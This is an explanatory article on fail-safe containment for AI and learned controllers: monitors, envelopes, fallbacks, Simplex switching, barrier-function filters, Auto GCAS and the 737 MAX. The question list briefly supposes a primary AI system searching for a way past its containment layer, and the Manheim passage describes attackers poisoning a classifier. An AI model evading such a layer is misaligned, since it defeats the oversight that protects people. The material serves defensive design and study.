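# Fail-safe design for AI systems: containment layers, safe defaults and their dependence on the application

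## What it means for an AI system to fail safely

In safety engineering, a system is fail-safe if a failure in it leads to a state with little or no harm. Fail-safe design is older than computing, and it has become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers usually cannot guarantee how an AI system will behave in every situation. They can, however, place a simpler mechanism between the system and the world that can block or replace its outputs, and decide beforehand what should happen when it does. The protection this gives depends heavily on the application, because stopping to wait for help is possible for a train but not for an aircraft in flight.

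### Valves, control rods and brakes

A relief valve on a boiler is one of the simplest fail-safes. A spring holds the valve shut, and when the steam pushes harder than the spring, the valve opens and the pressure falls without anyone having to notice the problem. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. If the power fails, the magnets release the rods, which drop under gravity and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Train air brakes work similarly. Air pressure in the brake line keeps the brakes off, so when a line splits or a carriage comes uncoupled, the pressure drops and air from a local reservoir applies the brakes.

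The reactor and the train both need a continuous supply of something (current, air) to keep running, and losing that supply is enough by itself to stop them. Engineers apply the same principle to information. An industrial alarm circuit usually carries current all the time, so a cut wire sets off the alarm instead of silently disabling it. An accelerator pedal sensor may use only the range from 20% to 80% of its scale, so the control unit can identify the 0% or 100% reading from a broken cable as a fault.

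A system that fails safely still causes disruption, as when a stopped train blocks the line. Fail-safe design also protects only against failures that somebody foresaw, so engineers go through a design part by part, listing how each part can fail and what would follow.

A safe state is a condition that a system can reach and remain in without causing unacceptable harm. For the train, it is standing still with the brakes on. Some systems have no safe state, or none they can reach quickly. An airliner at cruising height would be safe parked on the ground, but it has to keep flying for perhaps half an hour to get there. Because stopping such a system would be dangerous, engineers aim for fail-operational design, in which the system keeps working after a failure, perhaps in reduced form. They usually achieve this through redundancy. An aircraft may have several engines with separate fuel supplies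 and controls, or three identical units that do the same calculation and a circuit that compares their results. If one unit disagrees with the other two, the aircraft flies on with the two that agree. If those two later disagree, the whole set disconnects itself, because there is no way to tell which is right.

A fail-silent component delivers either the correct output or nothing. This helps the rest of the system, because a spare can take over from a computer that stops sending output, whereas plausible wrong numbers can cause errors in everything downstream. But a fail-silent component is not necessarily fail-safe. If an aircraft needs a computer's output to stay in the air and has no spare, it will crash if that computer goes silent.

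The safe action can also be counterintuitive. A pilot landing on an aircraft carrier pushes the throttle to full power at touchdown, because the aircraft has to take off again if the arresting wires fail to catch it. The spacecraft on the early Apollo missions to the Moon could not stop partway, so planners chose a path on which doing nothing was safe. If the engines had failed when the craft was due to enter lunar orbit, it would have coasted back to Earth.

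### Safe defaults and secure defaults

A safe default is the behaviour that designers choose in advance for cases of doubt, missing input or a failed component. Railways have a strict default: a controlled signal that no train is using stays at danger until someone clears it. Drivers also treat an unlit signal as a signal to stop.

Computer security has an equivalent principle called "fail-safe defaults", one of eight that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed in 1975 for protecting information in shared computers. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. A system that follows it denies access unless a rule permits it, rather than allowing everything that no rule forbids. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants permission will probably keep out a legitimate user, who will complain.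 An error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let the wrong person in, and nobody may ever notice. A large system will also always contain objects that its designers did not think about properly, and for those, denying access is the safer default.

Two of their other principles also matter for AI. A protective mechanism should be small and simple enough for someone to inspect line by line, because ordinary use does not exercise the paths an intruder would look for, and so does not reveal the flaws in them. It should also check every access, including those during start-up, recovery and shutdown.

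Denying by default protects secrets and property, but it does not always protect people. The standard example is an electric door lock in a burning building. A fail-safe lock opens so that the people inside can leave and firefighters can enter. A fail-secure lock stays shut so that a fire, or a fire alarm set off by a thief, does not open the building to strangers. Both are reasonable ways for a lock to behave when something goes wrong.

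Sometimes a designer can avoid the conflict. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which people outside cannot use to enter and people inside may use only in an emergency. This works because potential intruders are outside and the people who need to escape are inside, although the door also keeps out firefighters. When the person in need and the intruder make the same request through the same channel, such a mechanism cannot separate them, and the designer has to decide which error is worse. This problem comes up constantly in AI systems. A program that blocks every doubtful output follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle exactly, but it may leave a patient without a dose or a frightened person without an answer.

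### Monitor, envelope and fallback

Traffic lights use a small but complete version of the mechanism that engineers want to put around AI. A controller sets the sequence of the lights. A separate device, the conflict monitor, checks for faults and for combinations that must never occur, such as green in all directions. If it finds one, it overrides the controller and sets all the lights flashing. To do this, the monitor needs a list of dangerous conditions but no information about how to move traffic well.

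The arrangement is the same when the controller is an AI model. The primary system is the model, or any learned controller whose behaviour nobody can guarantee. A containment layer sits between the primary system and the world, and passes, changes or blocks its outputs. The envelope is the set of states or outputs that the layer permits. The monitor is the part of the layer that checks whether the system is about to leave the envelope, and the fallback is what replaces the primary system's output when the monitor trips.

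Much of the difficulty is in the words "about to", because a fallback takes time and the monitor has to act before the danger arrives. Suppose a tank is sound up to 10 bar, its pressure can climb by at most 0.2 bar a second, and the relief valve needs 5 seconds to open. The pressure can then rise by another 1 bar while the valve is opening. If the gauge may also read up to 0.3 bar too low, the monitor has to trip at a reading of 8.7 bar or less. In general, with a limit *L*, a fastest rate of approach *r*, a fallback that takes time *τ* and a measurement error of up to *e*, the trip point can be no higher than *L* − *rτ* − *e*.

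Pressures between 8.7 and 10 bar are harmless in themselves, but the tank's owner can no longer use them. Some rises into that band would have reversed on their own, and each of these now causes a false trip, an intervention when there was no danger. Raising the trip point reduces false trips but introduces missed trips, where there is danger and the monitor does not intervene. A faster valve or a better gauge narrows the band, which reduces both kinds of error. Without such an improvement, the designer can reduce one kind only by increasing the other.

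When dangerous outputs are rare, false trips are hard to avoid even with a good monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangerous outputs and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones, and one output in 10,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 outputs, it will stop about 100 harmless ones and, almost always, the single dangerous one, so about 99% of its trips are false. Whether this is tolerable depends on the fallback. Hardly anyone will mind a one-second delay, but if every false trip strands a vehicle in the road, the operator has a strong reason to loosen the monitor or switch it off.

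### Why learned systems need a containment layer

Many conventional machines also have monitors, but it is harder to show that an AI system is safe. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, engineers support a new system with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument relies on a precise specification, a systematic list of hazards, and the same input producing the same output. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI models, especially generative ones, undermine these assumptions. Instead of writing such a model line by line to a specification, developers train it on a huge body of data towards a low-level objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text. They find out afterwards what it can do, and some kinds of behaviour appear only in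 tests that resemble real use.

AI systems are hard to test because there is often no fixed right answer to test against. Testers can then support only a claim like "no worse than what we have now". If an application runs on another company's model, that company may also update the model after approval, with or without the application owner's knowledge, so the system in use is no longer the one the assessors examined.

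Lee and colleagues respond to this with better templates for the safety argument. Another response is to add a containment layer. If the layer holds no matter what the model does, assessors need to verify only the layer, which may be short enough to read in full. This approach depends on safe behaviour being much easier to describe than good behaviour. That is plausible for the distance between two cars but doubtful for a conversation, where the monitor tends to be another learned model, which brings back some of the uncertainty the layer was meant to remove.

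*Trustworthy AI*, a survey of engineering practice by Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), already described a fail-safe mechanism or fallback plan as an essential part of any AI system whose failure can cause harm or loss. It also recommended monitoring for unusual inputs, gradual drift in the data and declining performance, which are signs that a model may be working outside the conditions it learned from. Its examples of fail-safes were drones that avoid collisions and land safely after a fault, and driver-assistance systems that bring a car to a standstill. These machines have motion that can be measured and a resting state to aim for, so they are weak evidence about software that makes payments, deletes files or gives advice.

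### Three kinds of envelope

A person could in principle do the monitor's job, and "keep a human in the loop" is probably the most common suggestion for making AI safe. David Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, doubts that it works when decisions have to happen in real time. Machine learning runs orders of magnitude faster than human thought, often costs far less, and makes better use of large datasets, which is a large part of the reason for using it. Making every decision wait for a person gives up most of what the system was for, but without the wait the person is no longer in control. Manheim cites Richard Danzig's comparison of human decision-makers to riders crossing obscured terrain on powerful beasts they can barely assess.

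The argument is strong for a trading program but much weaker for a system that, for example, drafts decisions on permit applications, where a day's wait does little harm. Manheim limits the point to real-time interaction. He still thinks people are needed, because learned systems are vulnerable to deliberately deceptive inputs and fail to detect when their context has changed. He looks for a role for human judgement that does not depend on how fast people can react, and compares three ways of defining an envelope.

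A provable envelope comes with a mathematical guarantee. One example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for the position and speed of self-driving cars. If all cars obey the rules, they provably never collide. Inside such an envelope, the learned system can take any action. The method requires complete knowledge of the situation's dynamics, so it can be used in rather few settings.

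A heuristic envelope, or circuit breaker, needs no model of the system. Stock exchanges, for example, limit how far prices may move without relying on a theory of why they are moving. Such an envelope is easy to build and can prevent a catastrophe, but Manheim considers the assurance it gives much weaker, and he points to forms of market manipulation that continue despite the breakers.

A dynamic envelope, his own proposal, falls between the other two. Automated tools monitor the system and its surroundings, and people use those tools to help them adjust the limits as conditions change. The limits apply at machine speed, but people can take as long as they need to understand what is going on and adjust them.

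Manheim gives the example of a system that finds and bans propaganda accounts automatically. If the system keeps learning from live data, an attacker can run accounts that it correctly flags as propaganda bots, but whose messages also poison the classifier, the component that sorts accounts into bots and genuine users. Eventually the system bans accounts that the attacker has chosen. Manheim's safeguard is change-point detection, a statistical method for noticing that the distribution of data has shifted. When the bots' behaviour changes abruptly, the system either stops and waits for review or leaves the suspicious data out of its training until someone has looked at it. A reviewer can compare the shift with other data sources to see whether it belongs to a broader change or looks like an attack. A further limit could bar the system from ever suspending certain types of account without a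 human decision.

This uses human effort where it is practical, but it leaves two weaknesses that the paper does not discuss. An opponent can shift the bots' behaviour slowly, so that the change is harder to detect, or shift it abruptly to trigger a pause, during which the propaganda stays up. Manheim presents no experiment, said that to his knowledge no such system existed at the time, and called the approach a stop-gap. He also suggested that an industry consortium or a regulator could set the envelope instead of the company that runs the AI, and that suggestion remains a good one.

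### What the EU AI Act requires

General legislation has begun to include broadly similar requirements. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets technical requirements for "high-risk" systems. The category covers stand-alone systems for certain listed uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement (Annex III), and AI in products that EU safety legislation already regulates (Annex I).

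The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to deliver high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them intervene in their operation or interrupt them. Overseers should have a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is a reason not to make a person with a button the only monitor. *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not require such plans.

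As of October 2026, neither article applies. Both were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the amending law, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect six days before that deadline. It moves the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Its preamble cites, among other reasons, delays in preparing the technical standards that providers would need to comply. High-risk systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act's requirements apply less directly to civil aviation and machinery, where the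 Commission has to take them into account, or reflect them, when it writes rules under the separate laws for those products.

Neither article specifies what the safe state is for a given product. Article 14 is more or less based on the assumption that a system is safe once it stops. That is true of a program that ranks job applicants, since the applications can wait. But if a device keeps a patient supplied with a drug, the safety of a stop button depends on what happens after someone presses it, and the manufacturer has to work out what that should be.

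### Six questions to ask of any application

The work of designing a fail-safe therefore happens product by product. Six questions cover most of it.

1. Can the monitor measure the danger? Pressure and distance have gauges. Whether a paragraph of advice will harm the person who reads it does not, and a monitor that works from a poor proxy will make both kinds of error.
2. Is there a safe fallback? It may be a stop, a simpler controller, a refusal or a human being. In some applications every available action carries a risk, including doing nothing.
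3. Is there time to reach it? The warning has to come earlier than the danger by at least as long as the fallback takes, which is the *rτ* in the formula for the tank.
4. Does every effect pass through the layer? This is Saltzer and Schroeder's demand that a system check every access. A monitor on one channel gives no protection if the primary system can act through another.
5. What does a false trip cost, and who pays? The answer largely determines how cautious a monitor can be before people start to work around it.
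6. Is someone trying to defeat it? Steam does not look for the weak point in a valve. An attacker does, and may be after a missed trip or, as with the banned accounts, a false one. The primary system may itself search for a way past the layer, if getting past happens to help with the task it is pursuing.

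## Aircraft: a backup controller that takes over before a crash

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fighter went into a dive with its engine at full power. It fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover, and a recorded voice in the cockpit told him to pull up, but neither could help while he was unconscious. At about the time of the third radio call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

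This account comes from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the engineering method behind Auto GCAS. Control engineers call it run-time assurance when a containment layer protects a running system. In the F-16, the primary system is the human pilot, and Auto GCAS is conventional software with no learned parts. But the method does not depend on who or what is flying, and the tutorial presents it as a way to use neural networks and other controllers that nobody can fully verify.

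Aviation particularly needs such a method because designers of commercial aircraft have to protect against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. No test programme could show directly that a learned controller meets this standard, since a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

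Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a set buffer of the ground, the system starts the recovery, without judging how well the pilot is flying. On the F-16, the only recovery manoeuvre is a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). Engineers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots already knew it from their training.

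The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical in getting pilots to accept the system. To avoid doing harm, Auto GCAS stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a component it relies on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or start one by hand. To avoid interfering, the system does not act during landings, and the pilot can choose smaller buffers for low-level flying or turn it off. The designers accepted in advance that, because of these exceptions, the system will sometimes fail to act when it is needed.

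Pilots were much less willing to accept false trips. One told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no ground to avoid, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers therefore had to define how early was too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they were no longer comfortable. After each run, they rated the timing of the recovery and their own anxiety. From these results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still succeed. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, and so should rarely trigger the system.

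Auto GCAS entered service in late 2014. By September 2016 it had been credited with saving four lives, according to *Automation saves another pilot*, an article from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. A sponsored Defense One article, *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), puts the total at ten pilots and nine aircraft. An undated page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 12 saves. DefenceTalk reported a forecast, made before the system entered service, that it would save ten people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. By the 2020 count, it had saved that many people in about six years.

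Most of these figures come from the developer or from publicity for the product. A count of saves also leaves out false trips and any crashes that the system failed to prevent. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive is a clear save, but a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. Still, the saves happened in real aircraft, and most research on containing learned controllers lacks comparable real-world evidence.

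### The constraint set and the safe set

In run-time assurance, the primary system's output is the desired input, *u*des, and the command that reaches the aircraft's controls is the actual input, *u*act. The containment layer computes *u*act from *u*des and the current state *x* (a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading). It must keep the state safe and, within that limit, keep *u*act as close to *u*des as possible.

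A safety rule can be written as a function *φ*(*x*) that must not fall below zero. If two aircraft in formation have to stay at least 30 metres apart, for example, *φ*(*x*) is the distance between them minus 30. The constraint set is the set of all states in which every rule holds at that moment.

A system can be in the constraint set and still be unable to avoid a violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, so it has violated no constraint, but no driver could prevent the crash. The layer therefore has to work with a smaller region, the safe set, which contains only states from which the system can avoid violations indefinitely.

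The formal property is forward invariance. A set *S* is forward invariant if a system that starts in *S* stays in *S*:

*x*(*t*₀) ∈ *S* implies *x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for all *t* ≥ *t*₀

A safe set is a forward invariant set inside the constraint set. In the vocabulary of monitors and fallbacks, it is the envelope. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the controller, so a weaker fallback generally means a smaller safe set. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any available control could achieve.

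An aircraft descending towards flat ground makes the difference concrete. Let it descend at *v* metres a second, let the recovery take effect after a delay *t*, and let it then produce a constant net upward acceleration *a*. The aircraft loses *vt* during the delay and another *v*²/(2*a*) while the descent slows to zero. The recovery therefore needs a height *z* of at least

*z* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

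With *v* = 150 m/s, *t* = 0.5 s and *a* = 40 m/s², this is 75 + 281, or about 356 metres. A 5 g pull in roughly level flight gives a net acceleration of about 40 m/s², because gravity offsets 1 g. The constraint set contains every height above zero, but at this rate of descent the safe set starts at about 356 metres.

A monitor that tripped only on a violation would trip at height zero, when the aircraft had already crashed. Tripping at 100 metres would hardly help, because the aircraft would lose 75 metres before the recovery took effect and would hit the ground about 0.17 seconds later, still descending at 143 m/s.

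No single trip height works at every speed, either. Recovery needs only about 56 metres at 50 m/s, but 1,275 metres at 300 m/s. A fixed floor would cause constant false trips in low-level flying, or trip too late in a steep dive, or both. For the tank with the relief valve, the first term was enough, because the pressure stopped rising as soon as the valve was open. An aircraft keeps descending after the fallback begins, so it also needs the second term, which grows with the square of the speed.

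In the same example, an aircraft descending at 150 m/s must start its recovery by 356 metres to avoid a crash. It is 225 metres higher 1.5 seconds earlier, so under the 1.5-second limit a takeover above 581 metres is a nuisance. All allowances for errors in the map, the navigation and the aircraft's response have to fit within those 225 metres.

The formula is a simplification, because real ground is not flat and, in a steep dive, much of the wings' lift pushes the aircraft forwards rather than up. For complicated systems, a formula for the edge of the safe set may be impossible to find, or may be so conservative that it rules out most useful behaviour. The alternative is to simulate the fallback from the current state and see whether it works. Hobbs and colleagues call the use of a formula explicit and the use of simulation implicit. Auto GCAS uses the implicit approach, whose weakness is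 that small prediction errors tend to grow as the simulated path gets longer.

A simulation also covers only a limited time, but the vehicle has to stay safe after that. The usual solution is to require that the simulated path end in a small region that engineers already know to be safe. This can be a standstill for a car or a circle at a safe height for an aeroplane, which is probably the closest an aeroplane can get to a safe state until its fuel runs low.

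### Simplex: switching to a verified backup

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. In a Simplex system, a switch connects the machine to either the primary controller or a simpler, verified backup controller. The basic form repeats the following steps several times a second.

1. The monitor reads the current state and the primary controller's desired input.
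2. It predicts the next state if that input goes through.
3. If the next state is in the safe set, the switch passes the input on unchanged.
4. If not, the switch applies the backup controller's input.

If the system starts in the safe set, it is guaranteed to stay there whatever the primary controller does, because every input that comes from the backup or that the switch passes leads to another state in the set. The proof does not depend on the primary controller's design, so engineers do not have to repeat it when someone retrains or replaces the network. This helps with the problem that Lee and colleagues raised about models that change after approval, provided the backup, the monitor and the switch stay the same.

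The switch also needs a rule for giving control back. If it returns control as soon as the state is safe again, control may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, which is hard on the machinery and any passengers. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a person to assess the problem and hand control back.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out that neural networks usually run on large, general-purpose software that is open to attack and sometimes delivers its results late. When the primary controller is a neural network, they therefore put it and the safety functions into two isolated compartments on the same chip. The monitor, the backup controller, the sensors and the motors all belong to the protected compartment, so the network can reach the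 motors only through the safety layer. Either a late output or a dangerous one can trigger the switch to the backup. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the backup prevented failures caused by the learned part. Nesti and colleagues also warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable if the designer does not handle the changeover properly.

The basic design is built for one danger at a time, but an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. One research design deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it might cross the boundary to avoid the ground. A single integrated layer could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues note that integration adds a lot of cost and time. The simpler design is also easier to check piece by piece, although the part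 that chooses between dangers needs more checking.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the run-time layer for robots and vehicles that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. These models would help a machine interpret its surroundings and plan, but would not control it directly. The paper is a research agenda, and many of the difficult parts, such as turning uncertain perception into facts that a monitor can check, are still open problems.

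### Filters that change the input as little as possible

A car whose only safety intervention was full braking would be unpleasant to ride in. A filter avoids this by adjusting the desired input only as far as safety requires. Engineers usually build one with a control barrier function *h*(*x*), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge.

Suppose the state changes according to *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes how the system moves without any input and *g* describes the effect of the input *u*. At each control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

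*u*act = the *u* in *U* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*des‖²

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

*U* is the set of inputs the machine can physically carry out, and the first line gives the one closest to the desired input. The long term in the second line is the rate at which *h* changes, so the condition limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. The function *α* increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero, so *h* may fall quickly deep inside the safe set but may not fall at all at the edge, and the system cannot leave the set.

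The descending aircraft shows how this works in practice. Ignoring the delay, let *h* = *z* − *v*²/(2*a*), which is the height left over after the strongest possible recovery. Let *u* be the net upward acceleration, and let *α*(*h*) equal *h* multiplied by one per second. For a descending aircraft the condition then reduces to

*u* ≥ *a*(1 − *h*/*v*)

At 150 m/s with 150 metres or more to spare, the filter allows a steady descent to continue. With 75 metres to spare, it requires an upward acceleration of at least 20 m/s², half of what is available. With nothing to spare, it requires the full 40 m/s². A pilot who was already pulling up hard enough would not notice the filter.

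The filter depends on choosing a suitable *h*. Height alone, for example, does not work for an aircraft, because its rate of change is the rate of descent, which the acceleration command does not immediately affect. The condition then does not contain *u*, so the filter has nothing to adjust. A poorly chosen *h* may also leave the problem with no solution in some states, and Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for such cases.

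In a simulation of an object accelerating towards an obstacle, the Simplex versions did nothing until the object was close to the edge, then switched from full acceleration to full braking. The filters stepped in more gradually and kept the object slightly further from the edge, which made its motion smoother but left a little of the usable space unused.

The choice depends partly on who or what is normally in control. The Robotarium, a university laboratory that lets outsiders send in code to drive its small robots, uses a filter. Its operators cannot check every program, and users want the robots to follow their code as faithfully as possible. A filter would probably be a worse choice in a fighter. A pilot flying low on purpose would feel it altering the controls repeatedly, whereas Auto GCAS does nothing until it performs one recognisable manoeuvre.

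### Neural networks inside the fallback

With Simplex, engineers have to verify the backup controller instead of the primary. This is easier if the backup only has to roll and pull up once, but when many aircraft have to avoid each other, a verified backup may be as hard to build as a verified primary.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed how to do without one in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, computers that control physical machines.) Their decision module always stores a plan, a sequence of already checked commands that ends in a lasting safe condition. At each step, the primary controller proposes one command, and the backup controller proposes a way to reach safety afterwards. The module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, it becomes the new stored plan, and the primary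 controller's command goes to the machine. If it is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the module discards it and sends the next command of the old plan.

Only a checked plan can replace the stored one, so the system stays safe even if both controllers are wrong. The proof assumes that the initial plan is safe, the module works correctly, and its model of the machine is accurate. A module that rejected every proposal would also be safe but useless, so a second theorem shows that the primary controller's commands are always carried out if they always leave a way to recover and the other parts are good enough to find and recognise it.

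The main experiment used simulated F-16s, each described by 16 variables. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle and all flew towards its far side, so the primary controller's commands would have made them collide in the middle. The backup controller consisted of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were a compressed approximation of a lookup table that took up hundreds of gigabytes, and were designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The decision module's limit was a separation of 1,500 feet. For comparison, Mehmood and colleagues also let the networks steer the aircraft directly, without the module.

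| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With three aircraft, the networks alone violated even the 500-foot limit that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but turned them much further off course than necessary, and the decision module let them fly straighter. The same check therefore reduced both missed and needless interventions. With 15, the aircraft ended up circling the middle in something like a roundabout, a pattern nobody had programmed.

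The result is weaker evidence about real aircraft, because the module checked its plans with the same kind of simulation that stood in for the world. This made the model accurate by construction, and a gust of wind would eliminate the half a foot to spare in the last case. In a separate experiment with simulated ground robots, however, Mehmood and colleagues added sensor errors and disturbances to the check. Computing time may also be a constraint. Their laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it had to simulate 15 in turn, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Faster hardware would help, and the aircraft still have the stored plan when time runs out.

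### Shielded learning and current flight tests

This kind of layer can also protect a controller while it is learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. On a real aircraft or robot, some of those trials could destroy the machine. One response is to subtract reward for dangerous actions, but the right penalty is hard to find, and even a well-chosen one does not guarantee safety. Another is shielding, in which a run-time layer blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect.

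How best to combine a shield with training is still an open question. If the program isn't penalized when the shield corrects it, training doesn't discourage it from proposing dangerous actions, and it may come to depend on the shield. That dependence would be dangerous unless the machine always carries the shield. Some designs train on the corrections. Neural Simplex, for example, retrains the primary controller after the backup has taken over.

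Learned controllers now fly real fighters, with humans as a safeguard. The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent trained in simulation had flown this aircraft through manoeuvres to evade a simulated missile, as Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* reports. In August, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) described 27 intercepts over eight flights, in which an AI agent used data from an onboard sensor to fly towards a live target, a T-38 jet. According to Lockheed Martin, fitting the agents to the aircraft and testing them on the ground took three months.

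These are the developer's own accounts of its successes. Stickney writes in *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* that the agent in the February tests remained under full supervision and that people could override it. The flights therefore show that a learned controller can fly demanding manoeuvres with someone ready to take over, but they provide little evidence about an automatic layer of protection. A human monitor may have very little time to act, as the F-16's ten-second fall over Arizona shows.

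Auto GCAS's record does not settle the matter either, because its primary system is a trained pilot who wants to stay alive and rarely comes near the edge of the safe set. A learned controller that gains something by flying close to the edge might do so constantly, and would run into any error in the boundary much sooner.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a layer that trusted one sensor

The protective layer worked in the cases described so far. On the Boeing 737 MAX, however, an automatic protection caused two crashes. This protection, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was a conventional control program, not an AI system.

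Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which affected how the plane handled when its nose was high. The program monitored the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle was too large, MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It had a monitor and a fallback, much like Auto GCAS, and it acted without needing the pilots' approval.

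The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor read far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the type.

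Every one of those interventions was a false trip, in which the layer overrode pilots whose aircraft was in no danger of stalling. The pilots could stop it by switching off the motor that moves the tail. A different crew did this when they met the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and they landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but too late for this fallback to work, because the aircraft was already flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand.

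The theorems about run-time assurance hold for any primary controller, but they assume that the layer receives the true state *x*. In practice it receives only a measurement. If the measurement is badly wrong, even a correct program can steer a healthy aircraft into the ground, and the more power the layer has over the controls, the more harm it can do. A full verification of a containment layer therefore covers its measurements as well as its code.

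The developers of Auto GCAS had considered this kind of failure. If the navigation unit gave a false attitude, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general precautions, which are to check that each component is still sending its regular signal and that its values are plausible, and not to act on data that fail these checks. Boeing's revised version of MCAS compares the two sensors, stays off if they disagree, acts only once each time the angle rises too far, and never pushes harder than the pilots can overcome by pulling back.

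The safe default for both systems is therefore to do nothing when their data are in doubt and leave the aircraft to the pilot. This is sensible because the pilot is a competent primary system, and F-16s flew without Auto GCAS until 2014. If the primary system is a neural network that nobody can show to be safe, a layer that switches itself off leaves the aircraft with no protection. The layer then has to be fail-operational, which takes at least three sensors and spares for the computer and the power supply. Each addition costs money, adds parts that can fail and may give an attacker another way in. For these reasons Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would be enough, or where ordinary testing can show that the primary controller is safe.

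## Self-driving cars: keeping a learned driver within safe distances

A car is easier to contain than an aircraft in one respect, because it can brake to a standstill within seconds. But Auto GCAS protects an aircraft from terrain that is fixed and mapped, while most hazards around a car are people, who move and make their own decisions. The containment layer has to detect where those people are and rely on some assumption about what they might do next.

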